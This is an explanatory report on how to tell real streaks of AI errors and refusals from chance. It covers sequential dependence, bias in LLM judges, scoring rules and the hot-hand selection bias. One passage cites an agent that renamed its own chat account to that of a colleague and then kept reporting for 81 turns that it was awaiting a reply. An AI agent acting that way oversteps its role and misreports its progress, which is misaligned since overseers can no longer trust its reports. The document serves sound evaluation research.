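# Sequential dependence in AI model behaviour: telling real streaks from chance

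## What a streak can and cannot show

Evaluators of AI systems often score a model's behaviour many times within a single conversation or task, and the order of the scores can look meaningful. For example, a model might answer correctly for a long stretch and then make several mistakes close together, or refuse an improper request eight times and then grant it four times in a row. Statisticians call a link between earlier and later outcomes sequential dependence. Practical decisions depend on whether this link exists and what causes it. If one mistake makes the next more likely, a developer can reduce errors by removing mistakes from the model's history, and a forecast that assumes a constant error rate will be wrong on long tasks. Removing the mistakes won't help if they clustered by chance.

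Suppose an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) makes 20 tool calls during a task, and an evaluator scores each call 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is an error:

1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1

Six calls are errors, and five of them are consecutive, from the tenth through the fourteenth. Something may have gone wrong at the tenth call and stayed wrong through the fourteenth, as most people who read the transcript would conclude. An agent whose errors are independent will also produce a sequence like this now and then, and there are other ways to get one without any call influencing the next.

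### Terms

An *episode* is one complete conversation or agent run. A *turn* is a point in the episode where the behaviour of interest could occur and the evaluator scores it. In the example, a turn is a tool call. In a test of whether a model gives in to pressure, a turn would be each of the model's replies to a user who keeps pushing. An episode's *outcome sequence* is its ordered list of scores, and a *streak*, or run, is several identical outcomes in a row.

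The *chance model* is the hypothesis that every turn in an episode has the same probability of a bad outcome, independently of the other turns, like repeated flips of one weighted coin. If it holds, someone who knows the error rate cannot predict the next turn any better by also knowing how the earlier turns went. The AI's behaviour need not be random in any deeper sense.

*Sequential dependence* is any statistical link between earlier and later outcomes in an episode, whatever its cause. *Carry-over* is a causal effect of earlier turns on later behaviour. Economists call this state dependence, which Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, define as the causal effect of the previous period's outcome on the current one. They also point out that writers on streaks in basketball have often left it unclear whether they mean a correlation or a causal effect. A faulty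 server that spoils five consecutive turns creates dependence without carry-over. Carry-over can also make streaks rarer. If each mistake caused a model to take more care on the next turn, it would have fewer runs of errors than the chance model predicts.

### Rival explanations

A streak of errors can occur by chance, without any mechanism causing it. If the agent errs on a fifth of its calls, some transcripts will contain five errors in a row just because there are many transcripts. The only question is how many such transcripts to expect by chance.

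Unequal difficulty makes streaks more common even when no turn affects another. Suppose half of an evaluator's tasks have an error rate of 5% and the other half 35%, with turns independent within each episode. The average is 20%, but most of the errors fall in the hard episodes. By the formula below, the evaluator should expect about 28 streaks of five or more errors per 1,000 episodes of 20 turns, compared with about four if every episode had an error rate of 20%. Error rates also vary widely between real agent runs. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had human experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs. On questions that require facts from several documents, 64.6% of the steps in unsuccessful runs were incorrect, compared with 14.0% in successful ones; on a benchmark of tool calls, the figures were 31.9% and 3.8%. These gaps overstate differences in difficulty,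 since incorrect steps are part of what makes a run unsuccessful. Still, anyone who pools such runs and assumes a single error rate will find more streaks than that rate predicts.

Conditions can also change during an episode. The tenth call in the example might be the point where the task moved from looking up files to editing them, or where a database went offline for a minute. Fan and colleagues found that question-answering runs often went wrong at the start, through faulty reasoning or formatting, while runs with heavy tool use tended to fail later, when the agent broke a policy. A longer transcript can also lower accuracy even without earlier mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple adding task and found lower accuracy at turn 100 than at the start, even when every earlier answer in the history was correct.

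Some of the changing conditions lie outside the model. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of degraded answers. InfoQ (2025) reported that the problem first looked like ordinary variation but turned out to come from three separate infrastructure bugs. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, noted that this routing was "sticky", so an affected session stayed affected. A user in such a session could have received several bad answers in a row without any of them causing the next.

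The scoring method can also create a streak. Fan and colleagues told their annotators that once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as an error, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. The rule suits their purpose because it stops a reward system from crediting steps that build on a false premise, but it can mislead a study of streaks. If the tenth call in the example fetched the wrong file and the next four processed that file correctly, the rule would score that single mistake as five zeros.

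The remaining explanation is carry-over, in which an earlier error changes what the model does later. This is usually the explanation an evaluator hopes to confirm or rule out. For example, an agent types a wrong file path at its tenth call, the path stays in the transcript, and the agent copies it four more times before an error message prompts it to check the path.

Several of these causes can operate in the same episode. For example, a hard task can raise the error rate, one of the errors can then mislead the agent, and a strict scoring rule can lengthen the resulting streak. The outcome sequence contains only zeros and ones, so the evaluator needs the transcript, the scoring rule, the server logs, other episodes of the same task, or an experiment to tell the causes apart.

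### How the past reaches a language model

A basketball player's last shot can affect the next one through the player's body and memory, which nobody else can inspect. In a language model, there are fewer places to look for such an effect. The model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour, ordinarily stay fixed during an episode, so it does not tire or improve with practice as a player does. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface developers use to reach Claude models is stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation history with every request. Earlier turns can affect a later one only through the text in the model's context, stored memory, or the state of the environment in which the agent acts.

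An earlier error can affect later replies most directly through the context, which contains the model's own earlier replies, mistakes included, and the results of its tool calls. Models are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a likely continuation of a history full of errors may be another error. Sinha and colleagues observed this effect in models that answer without reasoning first, but not in the Qwen3 models that do reason first, so carry-over through the context needs to be tested for in each model.

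Stored memory matters when a system writes notes during one exchange and retrieves them in another. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated an error's effect through memory from its effect through the user's next question. They built 144 multi-turn dialogues and, at a chosen turn, replaced the model's reply with either a correct version or one that contained a single false statement, keeping the wording otherwise as close as possible. They then varied independently which version went to the component that updates the memory and which went to the component that generates the user's next question. This gave four continuations of every dialogue: error in neither place, in the memory only, in the question only, or in both.

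The error's influence generally faded as the dialogue went on, but it lasted longer when the error had entered through memory. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the question 27.5%, and repairing both 98.3%. Xiao and colleagues also found that an error could vanish from the model's ordinary replies and still appear when they asked about it directly. An evaluator who scores only the ordinary replies would record a recovery, and might later count the old error as a new one. The split between memory and question comes from constructed dialogues with small models (seven billion parameters) and varied with the design of the memory, so it could differ in other systems.

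The environment is easy to overlook because it is not part of the model or its text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

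Scored turn by turn, that is a streak of 81 bad outcomes, which no plausible constant error rate would explain. The turns are related because the early ones left the belief that Alex had received the question in the context, and a renamed account and a misdirected message in the chat system. Deleting the agent's memory of the episode would not have restored the account's original name. Whether the evaluator should count 81 errors or one is again a question of scoring.

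The pattern is common among failures. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and traced 71 of them to a fault in what they call task and knowledge state, meaning goals, plans, context, evidence and individual memory. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the transcripts, reading each one once. The larger limitation for studying streaks is that the sample contains only failures. It leaves out runs in which an agent made an early mistake, noticed it and went on to succeed, so an evaluator cannot use the figures to estimate how often an error persists.

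A model receives its past as material that people can read and therefore rewrite. A developer can write the earlier assistant messages by hand, as Anthropic states, and the model will continue from them. An evaluator can therefore give the same model the same next question after a history with five errors and after a history with none, and compare the results, whereas a basketball researcher cannot change a player's previous shots. However, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 returns an error if someone has altered the messages before a stored block of the model's reasoning, unless the developer chooses to have that block dropped.

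### How many streaks chance produces

Before looking for causes, an evaluator needs to know how many streaks to expect from the chance model alone. Let *p* be the probability of an error on each turn, *n* the number of turns in an episode and *k* the length of streak that would attract attention. A run of at least *k* errors can begin on the first turn, which happens with probability *p*^*k*. It can also begin on any of the next *n* − *k* turns, but then the turn just before it must be good, or the run would have begun sooner; each of these starting points has probability (1 − *p*) × *p*^*k*. Adding them up gives the expected number of such runs in one episode:

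*p*^*k* × [1 + (*n* − *k*)(1 − *p*)]

The same expression follows from the more general results in *Type II success runs of Bernoulli trials separated by a gap* (Dilworth and Mane, 2025). With an error rate of 20% and episodes of 20 turns, the expected number of runs of five or more errors per episode is 0.2^5 × (1 + 15 × 0.8), or about 0.0042, which is roughly four runs per 1,000 episodes. The paper gives a separate formula for the probability that an episode contains at least one such run. Here that probability is almost the same as the expected number, because two such runs in one episode would be extremely rare.

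The answer depends heavily on the error rate and on the length of streak:

| Error rate | Runs of 3 or more errors | Runs of 4 or more | Runs of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 117 | 22 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 348 | 99 | 28 |
| 40% | 717 | 271 | 102 |

*Expected number per 1,000 episodes of 20 turns, under the chance model.*

Doubling the error rate from 20% to 40% multiplies the number of runs of five or more errors by about 25. Lengthening the episode has a smaller but steady effect. At a 20% error rate, an episode of 200 turns has about twelve times as many such runs as one of 20. Streaks of good behaviour are more common. A model with a 20% error rate will average 1.3 runs of five or more good turns per 20-turn episode, and nearly a third of these episodes will contain ten good turns in a row. Such a streak is therefore weak evidence that a model has settled into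 a reliable mode.

The significance of the four-in-1,000 probability depends on how the evaluator found the transcript. If the evaluator picked it before seeing any scores, five consecutive errors would be surprising under the chance model and a reason to investigate. If the evaluator searched 1,000 transcripts for something odd, the probability of finding at least one such run by chance is about 98%, so finding one is almost no evidence against chance. The search is often wider than it appears. An evaluator who would have been equally struck by four errors in a row, a run of refusals, or errors on every other turn is more likely to find a striking pattern by chance.

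A count of streaks across all the transcripts is more informative than the most striking example. If there were 40 runs of five errors and the chance model predicted four such runs, the difference would be hard to attribute to luck. It would not yet point to carry-over, because the mixture of easy and hard tasks described earlier produces 28 such runs even when no turn influences another.

People are poor at making this allowance unaided. The *clustering illusion* is the tendency to mistake the streaks and clusters that inevitably turn up in small random samples for signs of a pattern. It arises because people expect small samples to vary less than they do. Ritzwoller and Romano trace the idea to a 1971 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on what they called belief in the law of small numbers, and report that experimental subjects asked to predict a sequence of independent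 outcomes underestimate how often streaks will occur. Similarly, people who invent a series of coin flips alternate too often and keep their runs too short. During the Second World War, Londoners developed theories about where German bombs were falling, although a statistical analysis published in 1946 found that the impacts closely fitted a random distribution. Such theories are even easier to form from a transcript than from a map, because the text around every error can be read as a reason for it.

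The best-known scientific argument about streaks also began with the clustering illusion. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the "hot hand", the belief that a basketball player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. They found no support for it in their data and called the belief "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". For three decades most researchers agreed. Then Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that the 1985 method was biased against finding streaks, and that the same data, once corrected, supported the hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano accepted that the method was biased but judged the available shooting experiments too small to settle how large the effect is or how many players show it.

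## Scoring turns without creating or hiding dependence

In basketball, anyone can see when a player shoots and whether the ball goes in. To get a similar sequence of outcomes from a language model, an evaluator has to decide which turns count as attempts and what makes an attempt bad, and choose a person or another model to do the scoring. Any of these decisions can add streaks that the behaviour didn't have or break up real ones.

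### Which turns to score

Scoring replies where the behaviour could not have occurred distorts the count of streaks. Suppose a user makes improper requests on turns 2, 4 and 6, asks harmless questions in between, and the model grants all three requests. Scoring only the replies to those requests gives three bad outcomes in a row, while scoring every reply and counting the harmless answers as good gives alternating good and bad outcomes.

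Counting harmless turns as good outcomes can also make independent outcomes look clustered. Suppose the improper requests come only in the last 10 of 20 turns, and the model grants each one with a probability of 40%, independently of the others. If the evaluator counts the first 10 turns as good, the overall rate of bad outcomes is 20%. An evaluator who assumes an independent 20% chance on every turn will expect about 117 runs of three or more bad outcomes per 1,000 episodes but find about 333.

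For agents, the opportunities are harder to identify, because a single step may be relevant to only one part of the task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, handles this by having a model judge identify which subgoal each step targets and then decide whether that subgoal was feasible at that point. The judge checks for progress only if the subgoal was feasible.

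The evaluator should decide whether a turn counts as an opportunity using only what came before the model's reply. If the reply can influence the decision, the evaluator will tend to exclude harmless replies as irrelevant and keep bad ones. Keeping each turn's original number also helps, because two consecutive opportunities may be fifteen turns apart, and an effect that fades quickly would not last from one to the next.

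### Defining a bad outcome in advance

Two careful people can place the same error on different turns. Wang and colleagues compared the earliest fault in each of 88 failed agent runs with the step that human labellers had marked as decisive, meaning that correcting it would have prevented the failure. The two coincided in 40 runs. The earliest fault came before the decisive step in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, and after it in 11. Both definitions are reasonable, but an evaluator who starts counting errors three steps sooner will record longer streaks.

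The written rule therefore has to specify whether a step that correctly builds on an earlier mistake counts as a new error, and what the scorer may know. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety conversations, the judge assesses each response against the information available at that point, so a response is not marked unsafe because of later evidence, or safe because of a later correction. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) formally requires that a turn's score depend only on the conversation up to that turn. Without such a rule, a scorer who knows that the episode ended badly may, in hindsight, mark down several of the turns before the ending and so create a streak.

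The evaluator should also choose the streak length before looking at the data. Choosing it afterwards gives the evaluator more chances to find a striking pattern, so the result needs a correction. If a choice made in advance turns out to be poor, the evaluator should report both versions. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, studied how a model's verdict on one item changes with the other items in the same prompt. They had fixed a measure of how much the choice of neighbouring items matters, but later realised that it gave too much weight to the first position. They published both the original result, 22–44% of the variation, and a corrected one of 10–30%.

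### How a grader can create streaks

Many evaluators use a second language model as the judge, and the cheapest way to use it is to paste in a whole transcript and ask for a score on every turn. By the time such a judge scores the twelfth turn, it has read the other turns and written eleven scores of its own. Suppose the agent's errors are independent at a rate of 20%, and the judge catches 80% of them. It normally flags 5% of good turns by mistake, but this rises to 15% when it has just flagged the previous turn. The recorded error rate will then be 28% after a recorded error and 20% after a recorded good turn, an eight-point gap created entirely by the judge.

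The verdicts of real AI judges do depend on what they have just read and decided, though not always in this direction. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) accept or reject the same 30 research proposals, one after another in a single context. They repeated this 200 times, in a new random order each time. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since each proposal appears once per batch and accepting a strong one leaves slightly weaker ones for the rest. With 30 proposals, that can explain at most 3.4 of the 6.4 points. The effect remained in all three judges after a statistical model adjusted for each proposal's quality. A judge with this tendency would break up real streaks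 of errors and make independent errors look too evenly spread.

Showing a judge a low earlier score can instead lower the score it gives next. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 calls. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.7 points, and the share of its verdicts above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. The researchers tried step-by-step reasoning and a warning to disregard the information in one case, and neither reduced the effect on scores. The prompt also gave an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the score. Still,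 a pipeline that passes one turn's low score to the judge of the next turn risks producing a streak of low scores.

A judge's earlier verdicts influence its later ones even when nobody presents them as scores. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. Over 84,088 calls, the most common verdict with a history differed from the fresh one in 15.3% of comparisons. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model was initially unsure, and five earlier turns had as much influence as fifty. The direction of the effect is less certain than its size. Temkit describes an overall pull toward "no", but the paper's formula and a check of two models' answer probabilities point toward "yes".

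These effects run in different directions, so an evaluator cannot correct for them by assuming that judges always exaggerate streaks. The experiments give evaluators reason to test their own judge, but the figures may not carry over to it because most of the judges tested are small or no longer current.

### Isolated, shuffled or in context

The simplest protection is to score each turn in a fresh call, either alone or with the user message before it, so that the judge can't react to neighbouring replies. But some errors are visible only with the history, such as a reply that contradicts one from six turns earlier. Shil and Samui compared a GPT-4o judge with and without the preceding conversation. On a benchmark of long conversations, its scores correlated with human ratings of individual turns at 0.66 with the history and 0.57 without. On six constructed dialogues with planted contradictions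 and changes of topic, its average F1 detection score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 60.4 with the history and 47.8 without.

For a study of streaks, this loss is worse than its size suggests, because an isolated judge misses errors that depend on earlier turns, and carry-over may well produce errors of that kind. Isolation does less harm when the material stands on its own. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), a judge given only the brief and the final proposal agreed fairly well with one given the whole conversation, scoring 0.73 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

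Shuffling takes fewer judge calls than scoring each turn in isolation. The evaluator mixes turns from many episodes in random order and has the judge score them in batches. The judge may still react to the previous item, but that item now usually comes from a different episode, so the reaction adds noise instead of following the order of turns in a transcript. This noise can be large. When Xie and Alanwar assigned 2,000 items to different random batches of 25, between 11% and 22% of the decisions on harmful comments and student answers changed, although overall agreement with human labels barely moved. The judges were five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters; larger ones changed 6–15% of their decisions. As with isolation, the judge also lacks each turn's history unless the item includes it.

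Mixing turns from different episodes in each batch guards against errors that shuffling within one episode does not. Li and Ding found that all three of their judges were stricter in some batches than in others. If each batch holds one episode, all its turns get the same strict or lenient treatment, and the episodes will seem to differ in quality. Mixing episodes also guards against changes in the judge. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a change of model version raised average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who grades episodes in the order they arrive could mistake such a change for an improvement in behaviour.

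A judge that reads the full transcript in order has the most information, but it may still score individual turns inaccurately. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, given entire failed runs, named the responsible agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%. Such a judge is a poor source of outcome sequences because it rarely identifies the step where a run went wrong.

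For most purposes the best compromise is one fresh call per turn, containing the conversation up to the reply under judgement but no later turns and no earlier scores. This prevents the judge's earlier verdicts from influencing it, but the earlier replies still can. Xie and Alanwar measured the two influences separately by editing single prompts. Different earlier verdicts changed 7–23% of decisions, and different neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. An evaluator can measure the remaining influence by planting errors. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests judges on agent runs whose correct labels the researchers know by construction, so any flag on a clean run is a false alarm. To study streaks, the evaluator would insert unrelated errors at random turns and check whether the judge flags the clean turns next to them more often than other clean turns.

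### Random grading errors hide dependence

A judge whose mistakes are independent from turn to turn causes the opposite problem. Let *s* be its sensitivity, the share of real errors that it flags, and *c* its specificity, the share of good turns that it passes. A good turn then has a probability of 1 − *c* of receiving a flag, and a bad turn a probability of *s*. The difference between these, *s* + *c* − 1, measures how strongly the recorded score responds to the real outcome. A link between two neighbouring turns has to pass through the grading of both, so the factor applies twice:

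recorded covariance = (*s* + *c* − 1)² × true covariance

Covariance measures how much two outcomes vary together. For neighbouring turns with a constant overall error rate *p*, it equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the error rate after an error and the error rate after a good turn.

Suppose an agent errs on 20% of turns overall, with an error rate of 36% after an error and 16% after a good turn. The true gap is 20 points, and the covariance is 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.032. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, its mistakes multiply the covariance by (0.80 + 0.95 − 1)² = 0.5625, which reduces it to 0.018. The recorded error rate is still 20% because the false alarms exactly replace the missed errors. Dividing the recorded covariance by *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16 therefore gives a gap of about 11 points. An evaluator who checked only the overall rate would see no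 sign of the judge's mistakes, even though they removed nearly half of the measured dependence.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Recorded gap (true gap: 20 points) | Five-error streaks recorded whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 18 points | 77% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 13 points | 59% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 11 points | 33% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 7 points | 17% |

*True error rate of 20%, with grading errors independent between turns.*

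The example judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) passes 30% of incorrect responses and fails 10% of correct ones, the same rates as in the last row. The paper estimates such rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and uses them to correct the overall score. With the same estimates, an evaluator can divide the recorded covariance by (*s* + *c* − 1)², although this also magnifies the sampling error if the judge is weak. Even a perfect grader misses some dependence when the outcomes only partly reveal a hidden state.

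Independent grading errors shrink the true gap by a constant factor, so they cannot create a link between turns where none exists. An observed gap is probably an underestimate, and a missing gap may only mean that the judge was noisy.

Recording errors can hide dependence or create it, and labour economists have met both problems in surveys that ask the same people about their jobs month after month. *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics* (Poterba and Summers, 1986) showed that mistaken answers create false moves into and out of work. If someone is unemployed for three months but wrongly recorded as employed in the second, they seem to have found a job and lost it. *A Generalized Model of Misclassification Errors and Labor Force Dynamics* (Feng, Hu and Sun, 2025) allowed the mistakes to persist from one interview to the next and found the opposite, that the recorded data had understated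 how much people moved.

Model judges can also make persistent mistakes, even when each turn is scored in a fresh call. A judge that misunderstands a particular database command will mark every correct use of it as an error. If the agent uses the command correctly five times in a row, the scores will show a streak of five false errors. The human-labelled sample should therefore include neighbouring turns from the same episodes, so that the evaluator can check whether a grading mistake on one turn makes a mistake on the next more likely.

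### When episodes stop early or turns are missing

Some test programs end an episode at the first failure. No turn then follows a failure, so no number of such episodes can show whether one failure leads to another. They can still show how soon the first failure tends to come.

Other episodes end at the first success, as when an agent retries until its code passes a test. Every turn after the first then follows a failure, so there are no turns after a success to compare them with. Averaging by episode also overstates the success rate. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the average share of successful attempts per episode is 69%, because an agent that succeeds at once scores 100%. Pooling all the attempts gives the correct 50%.

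Stopping can depend on the outcomes in less obvious ways. A program that stops after three consecutive errors will never record a longer streak of errors. If users tend to leave after a bad answer, the later turns come mostly from conversations that were going well. Where it is safe, the evaluator should fix the number of turns in advance and let the episode continue past failures. Otherwise, the evaluator should record why each episode ended.

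A run may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that a content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Scoring that answer as an agent's last turn would add a bad outcome to the sequence and might complete a streak.

A missing turn should stay in the sequence as a blank. Deleting it makes two separate turns look adjacent, and scoring it as bad can turn a short outage into a run of failures. *DailySafe* gives no credit for a case when the judgement is missing or invalid. This rule is cautious for an overall success rate but unsuitable for counting streaks. A better check is to analyse the data under extreme assumptions about the blanks. In Temkit's experiment, 7.1% of the answers were unreadable, and the share varied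 with the conversation history. The main estimate of the average effect was 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect could lie anywhere between 0.03 and 0.32, depending on what the unreadable answers would have been.

### Transcripts chosen for their streaks

An evaluator often starts looking for streaks after seeing a striking transcript, and may then collect others like it. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of error on each turn, independent of the other turns, and the evaluator keeps only 20-turn episodes with five or more errors in a row. In these episodes, an error follows an error about 62% of the time and follows a good turn about 25% of the time. Selection alone produces this 37-point gap. Choosing only failed runs can have a similar but milder effect, since runs with many errors are more likely to fail.

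Selection can also make a useless remedy look effective. In medical trials that admit only patients with a positive test, some of those positives are mistakes, so fewer patients test positive the second time even if the treatment does nothing. *Estimation of the intervention effect in a non-randomized study* develops a correction for this. Similarly, an evaluator who picks the streakiest transcripts, changes the agent's prompt and reruns the same tasks should expect shorter streaks whether or not the new prompt helps. To tell whether it helps, the evaluator needs to rerun the old prompt on those tasks as well. The transcript that raised the suspicion is still useful for deciding what to test, but the test needs new episodes or the full, unselected set.

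## Why the rate after a streak is biased

Once every turn has a score, the obvious way to look for streaks is to compare two error rates within each episode. The evaluator calculates the error rate on turns that come right after *k* errors in a row, then subtracts the error rate on turns that come right after *k* good turns in a row. The difference is the *streak gap*, written *D*ₖ. It is the same whether the evaluator tracks errors or good turns, so "success" below can mean either.

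Even when earlier outcomes make no difference, the gap averages less than zero. Miller and Sanjurjo named this *streak selection bias*. It makes a model with independent turns seem to correct itself after a mistake, and it may make a streaky model's turns seem independent. The bias comes from the arithmetic alone, so even a perfect grader would not remove it.

### Three coin flips

Their smallest example is a fair coin flipped three times. Someone writes down every flip that comes right after a head, then works out what share of those flips were heads. The eight possible sequences are equally likely:

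| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

In TTT and TTH no flip follows a head, so these two sequences drop out. For the other six, the average proportion of heads among flips that follow a head is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair and no flip affects another.

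The middle column contains four heads and four tails, as expected from a fair coin, but the average weights them unequally. HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than THT, which contributes a single tail. HHT and HHH have two recorded flips each, so each of these flips has half the weight of a recorded flip in any other sequence. Three of these four flips are heads, so the average underweights heads. An evaluator who calculates a rate for each episode and then averages the rates weights turns in the same way.

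Rinott and Bar-Hillel (2015), in *Comments on a "Hot Hand" Paper by Miller and Sanjurjo (2015)*, explain the bias as a property of ratios. The rate after a success is the number of successes that follow a success, divided by the number of attempts that follow a success. Each part gives an unbiased estimate by itself, but the two rise and fall together, which lowers the average of their ratio. In their example, a basketball player takes four independent shots, each with a 50% chance of going in, and the expected rate after a hit is 40.5%. If such players averaged 50% after a hit, that would be a sign of streakiness, though most people would read it as independence.

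### Why a selected turn is more likely to be a failure

Miller and Sanjurjo start their proof by restating the expected rate after a streak as a probability. They choose an episode at random from those with at least one turn that follows a streak of *k* successes, then choose at random one of that episode's turns that follow such a streak. The expected rate equals the probability that the chosen turn is a success. They then show that this probability is lower than *p*, the true probability of success.

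Suppose turn *t* is chosen from the turns that follow *k* successes. If turn *t* is a success, turn *t* + 1 also follows *k* successes and could have been chosen instead. If turn *t* is a failure, none of the next *k* turns can follow *k* successes. There are therefore fewer other turns to choose from when turn *t* is a failure, which makes it more likely to be chosen. Its being chosen is therefore evidence that it was a failure. The only exception is the last turn of the episode, whose outcome doesn't affect which other turns can be chosen, so its probability of success is exactly *p*.

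The three coin flips show the size of the effect. If the second flip is chosen, the first must have been a head. If the second flip was a tail, it was the only flip available, so it was certain to be chosen. If it was a head, the third flip was also available, so the second had a 1/2 chance of being chosen. Given that the second flip was chosen, a tail is therefore twice as likely as a head, and the probability of a head is 1/3. If the third flip is chosen, the probability of a head is 1/2. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall probability of a head is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

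The Monty Hall problem depends on the same reasoning. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The host may have had two doors to choose from or only one, and he was more likely to open this door if it was his only option. Switching doors therefore improves the contestant's chance of winning the car. Miller and Sanjurjo (2019), in *A Bridge from Monty Hall to the Hot Hand*, connect both puzzles to a rule that bridge players call the principle of restricted choice.

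The proof also holds when some turns are harder than others, as long as the outcomes are independent. The rate after a streak is still too low compared with the average probability of success on the turns selected.

### The size of the bias after one success

For *k* = 1, the bias has an exact formula. If an episode of *n* turns contains *n*₁ successes, the expected rate after a success is

(*n*₁ − 1) / (*n* − 1)

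This is the same as drawing from a bag without putting anything back. The preceding turn has used up one success, which leaves *n*₁ − 1 successes among the other *n* − 1 turns. After a failure, all *n*₁ successes are still in the bag, so the expected rate is *n*₁ / (*n* − 1). Subtracting gives the expected streak gap:

expected *D*₁ = −1 / (*n* − 1)

The number of successes has cancelled out, so this bias depends only on the length of the episode.

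The transcript of 20 tool calls at the start of this report had six errors, five of them in a row. Four of the six errors were followed by another error, as were two of the 13 good calls that had a call after them, a gap of 51 percentage points. If the same 20 scores were shuffled at random, the expected error rate would be 5/19 (26%) after an error and 6/19 (32%) after a good call. The right benchmark is therefore a gap of −5 points, and the observed gap exceeds it by nearly 57 points.

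An evaluator who knows the underlying rate *p*, but not the number of successes in a given episode, can use a compact formula from Janisch (2024), in *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic*. The expected rate after a success is

*p* / [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)] − (1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1)

The first term is slightly higher than *p* because episodes without a success before the last turn drop out, and the remaining episodes have more successes than average. The second term always outweighs this increase. For errors, the formula gives:

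| Turns per episode | True error rate 10% | True error rate 20% | True error rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3% | 14.2% | 44.5% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 16.1% | 47.4% |
| 50 | 8.2% | 18.4% | 49.0% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

*Expected error rate on the turn after an error, averaged over episodes, under the chance model.*

The bias is largest, relative to the true error rate, when errors are rare. In conversations of ten turns, a model that errs on 10% of its turns will appear, on average, to err on only 6.3% of the turns that follow a mistake. An evaluator could easily conclude that the model is more careful after a mistake.

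### Longer streaks

The bias grows quickly with the length of the streak. There is no simple exact formula for *k* above 1, although Miller and Sanjurjo give a procedure that computes the value by building up the sequence one turn at a time. Ritzwoller and Romano derived an approximation for the expected streak gap:

(1/*n*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(1 − *k*) − *p*^(1 − *k*)]

When *p* is 0.5, this simplifies to −(2^*k* − 1)/*n*, so the bias roughly doubles with each turn added to the streak. They also simulated 100,000 sequences of 100 fair coin flips to find the actual bias. For each streak length, they measured how often a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate would wrongly report streakiness if it ignored the bias.

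| Streak length *k* | Approximate gap | Simulated gap | False alarms (intended: 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.010 | −0.010 | 3.9% |
| 2 | −0.030 | −0.032 | 2.9% |
| 3 | −0.070 | −0.080 | 2.0% |
| 4 | −0.150 | −0.177 | 1.0% |

*Sequences of 100 independent turns with a success rate of 50%.*

The lower rate of false alarms here means that the test is stricter than intended and will miss more real streaks.

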